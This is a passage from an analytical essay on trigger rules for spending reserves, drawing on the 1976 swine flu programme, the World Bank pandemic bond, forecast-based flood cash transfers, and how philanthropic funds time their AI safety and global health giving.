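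Stallones, one of the experts Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed, summed up the vaccine advisory committee's logic as a table with four boxes. Public health is served if a programme curbs a pandemic, if there is a programme but no pandemic, or if there is neither. Only a pandemic without a programme does harm. The table therefore treats a false alarm as harmless, which lowers the trigger to zero, so the committee would have had to recommend vaccination even if the probability of a pandemic were one in a million. Neustadt and Fineberg call the table simplistic. The paralysed patients and the damage to the agency's reputation belonged in the box for a programme without a pandemic.

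Their other main criticism is that Sencer's memorandum combined two decisions. Manufacturers had to buy eggs and prepare the virus at once to have any vaccine by the autumn, but the decision whether to inject people could wait. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government could have made the vaccine and started injections only after an event that everyone would recognise, such as a second outbreak of a given size. If Sencer feared that a hostile budget office or a White House in an election year would block a later decision, an automatic trigger would have protected him from that as well.

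A calculation shows how much the separation matters (own example). Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, and vaccinating everyone at once would prevent a loss *L* if it did, with expense and side effects totalling *C*. If the only alternative is never vaccinating, vaccinating now is worthwhile when *L* is more than 10 times *C*. But suppose the vaccine is already in the warehouse, and officials who wait for a second outbreak would still prevent 80% of the loss. Vaccinating at once then prevents only the other 20%, and *L* has to be more than 45 times *C*.

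It is unclear whether waiting would have kept most of the benefit. Officials in some sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with vaccine in hand, they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. Sencer's plan had assumed three months. Influenza can cross a country in less time than that, and the officials were speaking after the event, when they risked nothing by sounding confident. Neustadt and Fineberg admit to the "hopeful light of hindsight". If waiting would have kept only 20% of the benefit, the ratio in the example falls from 45 to about 11, and vaccinating at once looks nearly as good as it did when the alternative was doing nothing.

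The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, told Congress in 1977 that when scientific data are very limited, the department should set points at which to formally re-evaluate a programme. Sencer replied that officials had re-evaluated this one in June, July and December 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that December may have been a real re-evaluation but reject the other two, because nobody had written down the assumptions that a review could check. The plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough, that the eggs would produce high yields of vaccine, that the public would widely accept it, and that no new liability law would be needed. Several of these assumptions proved wrong. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress had to pass a special law before the programme could start.

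They recommend asking a question that one scientist, Alexander, had in effect put to Sencer: what evidence, on which points and at what dates, would make us change course, and to what? Doctors who dislike stating probabilities can still answer it, and so can trustees who disagree about the prior probability. The trustees' successors will then know when to stop spending as well as when to start.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

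The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had an automatic trigger, which the swine flu programme lacked. The Bank launched it in 2016, after the Ebola crisis in West Africa had shown how slowly donors raised money for an outbreak. Its cash window held donors' money, which a steering body could release at its discretion. Its insurance window could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met set conditions. Investors put up that money through bonds and similar contracts, and received premiums in return for the risk of losing it.

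World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation for more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as judged by an independent firm.

Each condition makes a false alarm less likely. A disease that has killed hundreds of people in several countries and is still growing after three months is certainly an emergency, but by then the best time to contain it has probably passed.

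The Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance paid nothing. Its conditions for Ebola also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The money was meant to help keep outbreaks inside one country, which health workers had managed to do. The facility missed this window because its designers had chosen a trigger that withheld money unless the disease killed enough people in a second country.

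The cash window paid out $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. So a committee using its judgement released a small reserve in time, while a precise rule kept a much larger one locked up. This is only one comparison, and a committee can also delay or give in to pressure. The rule was strict partly because investors were unlikely to sell cheap insurance if a committee friendly to the beneficiaries could decide when it paid out.

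For COVID-19, the 12-week condition alone ruled out any payment before late March 2020. The growth condition was first met on 31 March, but the firm needed two weeks of data to confirm it and reported on 16 April. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each (own arithmetic). Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* puts the wait at four months from the start of the outbreak, and the last of the money reached recipients only by 30 September. KFF's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility To Disburse $195.8M, World Bank Says* collects news coverage describing critics' complaints about the stringent thresholds.

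In the Bank's defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. The money came fairly early for them if those case counts are right, which is doubtful for countries with few tests. But the facility could not pay for preparation or help a country that had no cases yet, so it could not fund the cheap early steps that matter most when an epidemic is on its way.

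Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and recipients received 1.8 times that amount. If the donors had kept the premiums in the cash window, they would have had less money but could have spent it sooner. On these figures, cash would have been the better choice if a dollar in the first weeks of an epidemic does more than 1.8 times as much good as a dollar four months in (own arithmetic). That seems likely for containing an outbreak and less likely for treating patients. The comparison also slightly favors the insurance, because it assumes that a pandemic triggers the payout. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

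### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies have found it easier to act early against floods. Under *forecast-based financing*, an agency agrees in advance on a forecast that will release money, on what the money will buy and on who will get it. Forecasters usually reason about such decisions with the *cost-loss rule*. If acting costs *C* whether or not the flood comes, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is greater than

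*C*/*L*

If digging drainage trenches costs $20 a household and would prevent $50 of damage, the agency should dig at any probability above 40% (own example). The trustees' trigger is the same rule, with *C* = *W* − *v*, the value of waiting minus the ordinary good the money does now, and *L* = *V* − *v*, the extra good it does in a window.

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross set a trigger without good figures for either *C* or *L*. Disaster managers considered the consequences of acting successfully, failing to act before a flood, and acting "in vain", when no flood came. Each then said how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. They settled on about five in ten for handing out water purification tablets and jerry cans, digging trenches and moving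 food to high ground. They dropped evacuation because around a quarter of them would not accept even one needless evacuation. An agency that evacuates people needlessly loses much of its standing with them and with politicians.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues used forecasts from a global river model that nobody had adjusted to the local rivers. Only one gauge in the area recorded river flow, and they could compare its readings with the forecasts on about five and a half years' worth of days. They also had eight written reports of floods in one of the project areas between 2009 and 2014. They used these data to look for a forecast probability that would keep false alarms below half of all alarms. An alarm counted as correct if the flood came while the action still protected people, which was 30 days for the tablets and 90 for the trenches. The team could not act again until that period ended.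 The trigger first released money in November 2015, and flooding was later reported in one of the project areas.

One success shows very little about whether a trigger stays within a 50% limit on false alarms. Even after ten alarms, a system whose alarms were false exactly half the time would have a 17% chance of producing seven or more false ones (own arithmetic), and the managers might wrongly abandon it. Andrea Ficchì, of the University of Reading, describes a later attempt to address this problem by running the model on the weather of the previous 21 years. The Red Cross could then see how often each possible trigger would have been wrong at each place and number of days ahead.

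The 50% limit is also looser than the cost-loss rule. Suppose half of an agency's alarms have a 70% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. On average half are false, so the agency is within its limit. But if *C* is half of *L*, it should ignore the 30% alarms (own example). Trustees who limit their overall share of false alarms would make the same mistake, because the right test applies to the weakest signal they act on, not to the average.

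The best-studied release of money on a flood forecast took place in Bangladesh in July 2020. The United Nations' emergency fund had promised the money in advance, and its release depended on forecasts for one gauge on the Jamuna River. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger. The first stage required a better than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river would stay above its one-in-five-year flood flow for three days. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began telephoning households to check their details. The second stage, met on 11 July, required a forecast, five days ahead, of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. From 14 July the agency sent 23,434 households about $53 each, roughly two weeks' spending on food. In the 2019 floods, the equivalent money had arrived 100 days after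 the peak.

The agency had time to contract only one mobile-payment company, so households on its lists without a working account at that company got nothing. Pople and colleagues used these households as a comparison group, although it was not randomly chosen. They interviewed 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had not, ten to twelve weeks later. In the comparison group, 80% of households said their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, and the share was about four percentage points higher among selected households. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2.0 in the comparison group and 0.4 points higher among selected households. Selected households were also 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety, and they lost somewhat fewer animals, crops and possessions.

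The biggest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a second survey, five months after the payments, 29% of the comparison group remembered going a whole day without food, compared with about 11% of the people the agency had paid. By then, the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, but adults in the paid households were eating better.

These effects are modest and fairly believable. The groups were alike in most ways the researchers could check, but the selected households had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or possessions from before the flood. People with a working account may also differ from those without one in ways that no survey recorded. The study compares early money with no money, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the money arriving early.

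*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest randomised trial, which covered 138 villages in Nepal, where the flood came in October 2022, and 300 in Bangladesh, where it came in July 2024. Villages received the same sum either within days of the flood's peak or later, about six weeks after the peak in Nepal and four in Bangladesh. A third group in Bangladesh waited two months. Before the later payments, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on an index of diet, cut back less on food, and reported less depression and greater satisfaction with life. Once both groups had their money, they no longer differed.

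In that second round, the late group was doing no better than the early group, even though it had only just spent its money. This suggests that early payment produced a gain without a later loss, rather than merely moving the benefit forward. The gain is small, and it comes from getting a small sum about a month sooner. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Acting before disaster strikes* (Burke, Balana and Clingain) reports that, in a randomised study in north-east Nigeria, households paid before a flood prepared and invested more than those paid after it. *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis* (Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues, 2025) found that displaced people in South Sudan used an early payment to strengthen their shelters, which reduced harm from the flood as well as theft and conflict in the camps. It found no substantial effect on household welfare.

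All of this evidence comes from true alarms. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so their trial does not measure how much money an agency misdirects when it relies on a forecast. Pople and colleagues say acting on a prediction is worthwhile only if the errors are small or the benefit of acting early is large. They think the forecasts for this river are accurate enough.

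They also point out that cash sent before a flood that never comes still goes to very poor people. Suppose money paid before a flood does 1.5 times as much good as money paid after it, and an agency that holds its money when no flood comes keeps 95% of the value for next time. If a false alarm does no good, the agency should pay early only when the probability of a flood is above about 66%. If a needless payment does half as much good as one made after a flood, the threshold falls to about 47% (own example). An agency can therefore act on weaker signals when it gives cash than when it evacuates people. So can trustees if they can fund something that would be worth having even if the signal proves false.

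### Why floods are easier than crucial windows

A river like the Jamuna passes its one-in-five-year level about four times in 21 years, so fifty such rivers would give forecasters about 200 floods to learn from (own arithmetic). Not all of these would be independent, because neighbouring rivers flood together. Forecasters can move the trigger up or down, count the hits and false alarms that would have followed, and check their choice against the next few seasons.

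Officials in 1976 had far less evidence about influenza. Neustadt and Fineberg mention three pandemic years, 1918, 1957 and 1968. Three cases are enough for a rough prior of about one in 20 for any given year (own arithmetic), but too few to show how often a handful of infected soldiers leads to a pandemic. For a crucial window that opens once in thousands of years, or only once ever, the trustees have no past cases to count and can rely only on their own judgement that a signal means a 1% chance rather than 0.01%.

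The signals also differed in strength. The flood agencies acted at probabilities of around a half or more, the pandemic insurance paid only for an emergency already in progress, and the Allies knew the date of their own invasion. Only the swine flu programme spent heavily on something that its own advisers thought would probably not happen. Some of the scientists estimated the probability of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and their estimates played no part in the decision. This one false alarm cannot count for or against Lewis's rule, because acting on a 1% signal, as the rule allows, should lead to a false alarm 99 times in 100.

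These reserves also didn't have to last long. The double agents kept their credibility for a few years, the investors' money was at risk for three years, and the flood funds wait from one season to the next. So the slow losses that determine whether a fund should wait for centuries had little time to occur. Records from rivers can help trustees write a clear trigger and release money in stages, but the values of *p* and β used in the trigger must come from other sources.

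## How have long-term donors applied the argument?

Flood agencies decide in advance what will trigger a payment, but charitable donors who save for a moment that may be decades away have mostly left that decision to whoever is in charge when it comes. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away their wealth, launched one of the few reserves for such a moment, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, in November 2021 as an emergency fund for humanity.

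### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund began with $1 million from early supporters. A committee of five, including Philip Trammell, manages it, and the money is invested in a low-fee global share index. Founders Pledge's web page for the fund, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, gives the balance as $3,249,320. At the 7% annual return Founders Pledge uses in its projections, and without new donations, the balance would reach $10 million in about 17 years (own arithmetic).

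The committee is to make a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". Until then it makes one small grant a year, of less than 1% of the fund, to keep in practice. The 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The four grants since 2022 total about $12,000 (own arithmetic). *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (Founders Pledge, 2024) reports that no need or opportunity had yet justified a large grant. Founders Pledge describes 2025 as another quiet year, which it says a fund of this kind should expect.

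The fund's numerical rules concern its own growth. It will widen its investments at $10 million. It will become an independent charity at $100 million, or after ten years if it then holds at least $10 million. Neither the web page nor the announcement gives a probability, event or strength of evidence at which the committee must spend, although the announcement refers readers to a separate grant-making policy. The word "extraordinary" is loose enough to allow different rules. A committee that took it to mean "probably a crucial window" would spend on almost no weak signals. If the committee took it to mean "better than anything we expect to see again for a long time", it would be following Lewis's rule.

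The fund has had one practice run at deciding when to spend, which Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes. When the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder of work on nuclear security, left that field, the committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers whether to respond. The researchers estimated that the field would be short by more than $7 million. A $2,000 grant towards that would have been mostly symbolic, so the committee spent the money on an analysis by Alex Toma, who ran an association of funders in the field. She estimated the gap at about $5 million a year after 2023 if no other large funder arrived. She also thought that some organisations had been on "philanthropic life support" for years and might reasonably close, and that the next few years could be a brief chance to reshape the field.

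Even if the committee had wanted to step in, the whole fund, then about $2 million, would have covered the gap for about five months (own arithmetic). But a big advantage of using a major funder's departure as a trigger is that everybody can see it. Founders Pledge recommends databases of who funds what, and quick forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether a replacement will appear. A committee could use these to set a rule, promising to release a tenth of the fund if giving to a listed field fell by half within two years and forecasters put the chance of a replacement below 30% (own example). It would then have answered the question Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to ask in 1976, namely what evidence would make them change course.

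Signals about AI are harder to write down, and Founders Pledge leaves the judgement to its donors. They can give to its Patient Philanthropy Fund or to its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends money as it comes in. *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* describes two imaginary donors, Alex and Bo. Alex expects transformative AI soon and is broadly optimistic about current safety research, so Alex gives 80% to the spending fund and 20% to the patient one. Bo does the reverse, because Bo thinks that future AI will differ so much from today's that current safety work may be worth little, and that progress, when it comes, may be sudden and require enormous sums.

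Founders Pledge concedes that such splits do not maximise expected value, since a donor who thinks one fund is even 2% better should apparently give it everything. It defends splitting on the grounds that nobody's estimate is that reliable. This defence is weak for small donors, who gain nothing by splitting, but better for Founders Pledge itself, which can see the total in each fund.

### The "last dollar" test

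Coefficient Giving is far larger. It advises several donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Early on, its staff asked how good a grant had to be to be worth making instead of saving the money.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, called this the "last dollar" question. Money the organisation saves today in effect adds to what it gives at the end, when it is using up its capital. A grant is worth making now if it does more good than that last dollar will. This also compares spending with the value of waiting, *W*, but Karnofsky estimated the last dollar's value directly instead of deriving it from future signals.

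In 2015 the organisation's benchmark was cash given to the world's poorest people, because it expected to be able to give away billions that way in any of the next twenty years. A year later, Karnofsky tentatively guessed that the last dollar would do more good than the top charities of GiveWell, which by GiveWell's estimates were themselves three to seven times as good as cash. He imagined four developments that might reveal much better uses for the money:

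- new conclusions about the moral value of the far future
- new conclusions about the moral importance of animals
- billions of dollars' worth of good opportunities in an outstanding cause, such as risks from advanced AI or pandemics
- something nobody had thought of.

If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities, the chance of at least one would be

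1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

and five times 34% is about 1.7, so saving would win even if the money did no good at all in the other cases. But independence matters a great deal here. If the four possibilities came true together or not at all, the chance would be only 10% and the last dollar would be worth half as much as a gift today. What happens in the disappointing cases matters even more. If the donor could still fund the top charities later at the same cost, saving would be worth 2.4 times as much as giving with independence and 1.4 times as much without it (own arithmetic). The case for saving therefore rested heavily on good present opportunities staying open, which the eradication of smallpox shows that they may not.

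Karnofsky did not let the test alone determine spending. He had changed his mind about the value of the last dollar within a year and expected to change it again, and each reversal could in principle have moved more than $100 million a year. Charities and other donors cannot plan around swings that large. He therefore kept to a budget of 5% of available capital, reviewed the division between causes about once a year, and reduced funding for any cause gradually. Adjusting slowly is sensible when the estimate is this unstable, but it would be a poor policy if the window for acting lasted only two years.

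A later update from Open Philanthropy replaced the single benchmark with a plan to divide the organisation's capital into buckets, each with its own standard for grants. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts the standard for the global health and wellbeing bucket at about 1,000x, meaning each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that is a year of healthy life for every $100.

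This bar is the closest either organisation's policies come to a written trigger, but it is a threshold for the value of a grant, not for the evidence that a crucial moment has come. It can stand in for an evidence threshold because, when a crucial moment becomes more likely, grants that would help in it gain expected value and more of them clear the bar. That works only if staff include the chance of such a moment in their estimates, and the bar comes with no instructions for doing so.

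Coefficient Giving's funding bar was about 2,000x until 2026. Lowering the bar means funding weaker projects. If returns are logarithmic, halving the bar doubles the best amount to spend. If returns fall more slowly, with a curvature of 0.5, halving the bar quadruples that amount (own arithmetic). Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly for GiveWell's recommendations than for the rest of its health giving. Partly for this reason, it raised its 2026 commitment to those recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a one-off surge.

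### Patient and urgent longtermists

*Longtermists*, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, often call themselves "urgent" if they expect critical junctures within the next few decades and "patient" if they expect them later. These labels don't determine whether someone should spend or save, because giving money away now may be the best way to have resources later.

Training people and building a community are forms of saving, so a patient donor should fund them if they will bring in resources faster than shares grow. Suppose a community's resources grow by 15% a year for twenty years, until it can attract no more people, and then by 5% a year, the same rate as shares. After a century they would be worth about 810 times the original sum, compared with about 130 times if the donor had bought shares at the start (own arithmetic).

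However, the period of fast growth is limited, so starting it today may only make it happen sooner. In the example, a donor who held shares for eighty years and then paid for twenty years of fast growth would also end up with 810 times the original sum, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The argument for paying now therefore depends on a further reason, such as a risk that the opportunity will close or a benefit from having the larger community in the meantime.

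The new resources must also be as useful to the donor as money would be. Ten researchers who will work only on AI are of little help if the crucial danger turns out to be a disease. People may lose interest or support a milder version of the donor's aims. A patient donor has to count these losses, just as they would count losses from theft and capture when saving money in a fund.

Urgent donors have a reason to hold cash that patient donors lack, so an urgent donor may keep a large balance even when a patient one has spent everything. Someone who expects several excellent opportunities before 2050, each open for a few months, should not tie up all their money in projects that take sixty years to produce benefits. A donor who thinks this century is ordinary can put everything into such projects, for example by funding better voting systems or schools.

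Even a patient donor who wishes that the whole community spent less may find one project, neglected by the others, that beats any investment.

In Wiblin and Harris's (2020) interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, MacAskill took a similar view of saving. He still doubted that the present was the most influential time, and he counted movement building as well as money as a way to save for a later one. By then he had lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction in the next hundred years, and AI stood out less to him as a pivotal technology than it had before. He recommended building a culture more than a fund, and wanted effective altruism to get its ideas right and stay friendly to other value systems, because ideas have a good record of lasting for centuries. Since that interview in January 2020, many donors have come to think that very capable AI is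 much closer.

### How the date of very capable AI changes the advice

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He could imagine that several years later transformative AI would look "more robustly imminent", with billions of dollars' worth of opportunities to reduce the risk. He had seen few good grants so far, so the organisation would try to build up the field in the meantime. Lewis described a very similar strategy three years later.

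Ten years later, the money is being spent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million across this portfolio in August 2026 alone. The head of this work writes that "we're at a critical moment" and that many experts now think transformative AI may come within the next few years.

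A signal about AI explains only part of the increase. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* mentions its founders' ambition to spend everything in their lifetimes, which rules out saving for a distant century. But growth in proportion to assets would have raised the $168 million to only about $250 million (own arithmetic). The rest must come from shorter timelines, better opportunities and the expectation that other donors will soon contribute more.

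How fast a donor should spend depends on when they expect transformative AI to arrive. The effect can be calculated with the earlier formula for a single donor, *s* = *r* − (*r* − δ)/η. If money can reduce the danger only before transformative AI arrives, the chance of arrival is the same every year, and the fund also faces the 0.7% yearly risk of loss used earlier, then δ is the sum of these two yearly probabilities. The table gives the share of the fund to spend each year if investments earn 5% (own calculations).

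| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | no best rate | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% within 25 years | 1.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 50% within 10 years | 10% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| 50% within 3 years | 43% | 24% | 14% |

The top row uses Karnofsky's minimum figure from 2016. In the two columns that have a best rate, that rate is below the 5% budgeted at the time. Someone who expects arrival at any moment should spend several times as fast. The arrival date matters most when returns diminish slowly, because a donor whose hundredth grant is nearly as good as the first loses little by hurrying. A donor who would quickly run out of good projects should keep some money even on the shortest timeline.

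Few donors are sure which row of the table is right. A donor with logarithmic returns who gives equal weight to the last row and to a 50% chance of transformative AI within 25 years should start by spending about 6% a year. This is less than the average of the two rows' rates, 24% and 3.5%, because the formula divides the fund by the average time it has to cover, and the money may have to last for decades. If ten years pass without transformative AI, the longer timeline becomes much more likely and the rate falls to about 4% (own arithmetic).

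This calculation leaves out Bo's worry that work done long before arrival may be useless. If only work done in the last two years counts, the donor should wait for warning and then spend very quickly. That plan depends on turning money into work in time, which Coefficient Giving finds is its main constraint. It says staff time limits what it can achieve, and that organisations take so long to hire and plan that resources received today are worth more than resources received in two years. If investments return 5% a year, this is true when a dollar spent on the work loses more than about 9% of its usefulness over those two years (own arithmetic).

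The organisation has changed its procedures to match. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution. Faster approval means less checking, so some of these grants will probably be mistakes that a slower process would have caught.

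Coefficient Giving also says that most of this work would be worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long. If so, a false alarm wastes much less money, just as cash that an aid agency sends to poor households before a predicted flood still helps them if the flood never comes. One of its teams plans for a timeline of a few years, while the others hedge across different timelines.

Shorter AI timelines also affect giving unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health programmes will need less money. If so, a fixed sum for global health should go out sooner. The two leaders who signed the decision to spend sooner have different AI timelines. They gave this argument as a secondary reason, and their main reason was the money they expect other people to give.

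### The money expected from AI shareholders

Many people who own shares in AI companies plan to give large sums to causes that effective altruists support. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said these new donors would give around $40 billion a year, four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the donors spent 10% of their assets annually.

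That implies assets of about $400 billion. With 5% returns, spending 10% a year would halve them in about 12 years, while spending 5% a year would keep them roughly constant (own arithmetic). The choice between these rates affects the total given in the first decade more than most disputes about which charities are best.

*Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series of posts from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argues that the world can quickly use donations from AI wealth. One post cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that this wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and proposes developing and delivering new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people. Another argues that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively.

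If other donors will soon pay for the best projects, a dollar that an existing funder saves now will go to a weaker project later, so existing funders have reason to spend before that money arrives. Coefficient Giving wants to smooth total funding over time and help charities grow enough to absorb the money. It says in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that a big question is whether there will be enough concrete plans, and leaders ready to carry them out. It also admits that the expected wealth depends on very volatile assets and may never appear.

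Spending now can be better than saving even if a field's funding is unlikely to grow. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that investments earn 5% a year, and that the field's spending in three years will be either the same as now or twice as large. Spending now is better if the chance of doubling is above about 27%. If spending might instead grow twentyfold, the threshold is about 14%. But if a dollar spent in haste does a quarter less good, these thresholds rise to about 70% and 37% (own arithmetic).

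How much donors should spend now depends heavily on how quickly charities can grow. *What if the third wave is a puddle* is sceptical that donors can place billions within a year, as they expect to. It cites Allardice's argument that large sums are hard to absorb mainly because of the size of the market, and adds that founding new organisations today does not solve this, because testing and expanding a programme takes years. But it argues that established health programmes, cash transfers and vaccination could productively use a large part of a windfall, especially if giving rises steadily. On that view, donors should spend what good programmes can use now and save the rest.

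Effective altruists have another reason to be cautious about spending quickly. In 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its founders were financing many of the movement's projects, and some members complained that easily available funding was attracting applicants who only pretended to share their aims. Money from AI companies adds a conflict of interest, because charities may hesitate to support a pause in AI development or strict regulation if their donors still hold shares in those companies. Slower spending gives charities time to set rules about this, but it also prolongs the conflict unless donors sell their shares.

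Selling AI shares and giving away the proceeds are separate decisions. The Next Web (2026) argues that if AI shares fall sharply, the budget for checking the safety of AI will shrink just as the case for checking it grows. A donor can reduce that risk by selling now and holding something safer, without spending the money any sooner.

Whether that is wise depends on whether money would do more good after the shares rise or after they fall. Suppose they are equally likely to rise or fall by 80%, and that a dollar does four times as much good in one case as in the other. If money is most useful when AI advances quickly and the shares rise, $100 kept in them has an expected value of 370 units, against 250 in cash. If it is most useful after a crash, the shares' expected value is only 130 units, and that of cash is still 250 (own example). Donors who fear a leap in AI capability may therefore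 want to keep some AI shares in their reserve, despite the conflict of interest, and those who fear a collapse in safety funding should sell.

Ordinary donors face a smaller version of the same choice. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a couple who had given half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%, because giving seemed very urgent. Even so, their net worth rose by 18% after inflation that year. Donors whose investments do that well can feel that they are depleting their savings even while those savings grow.
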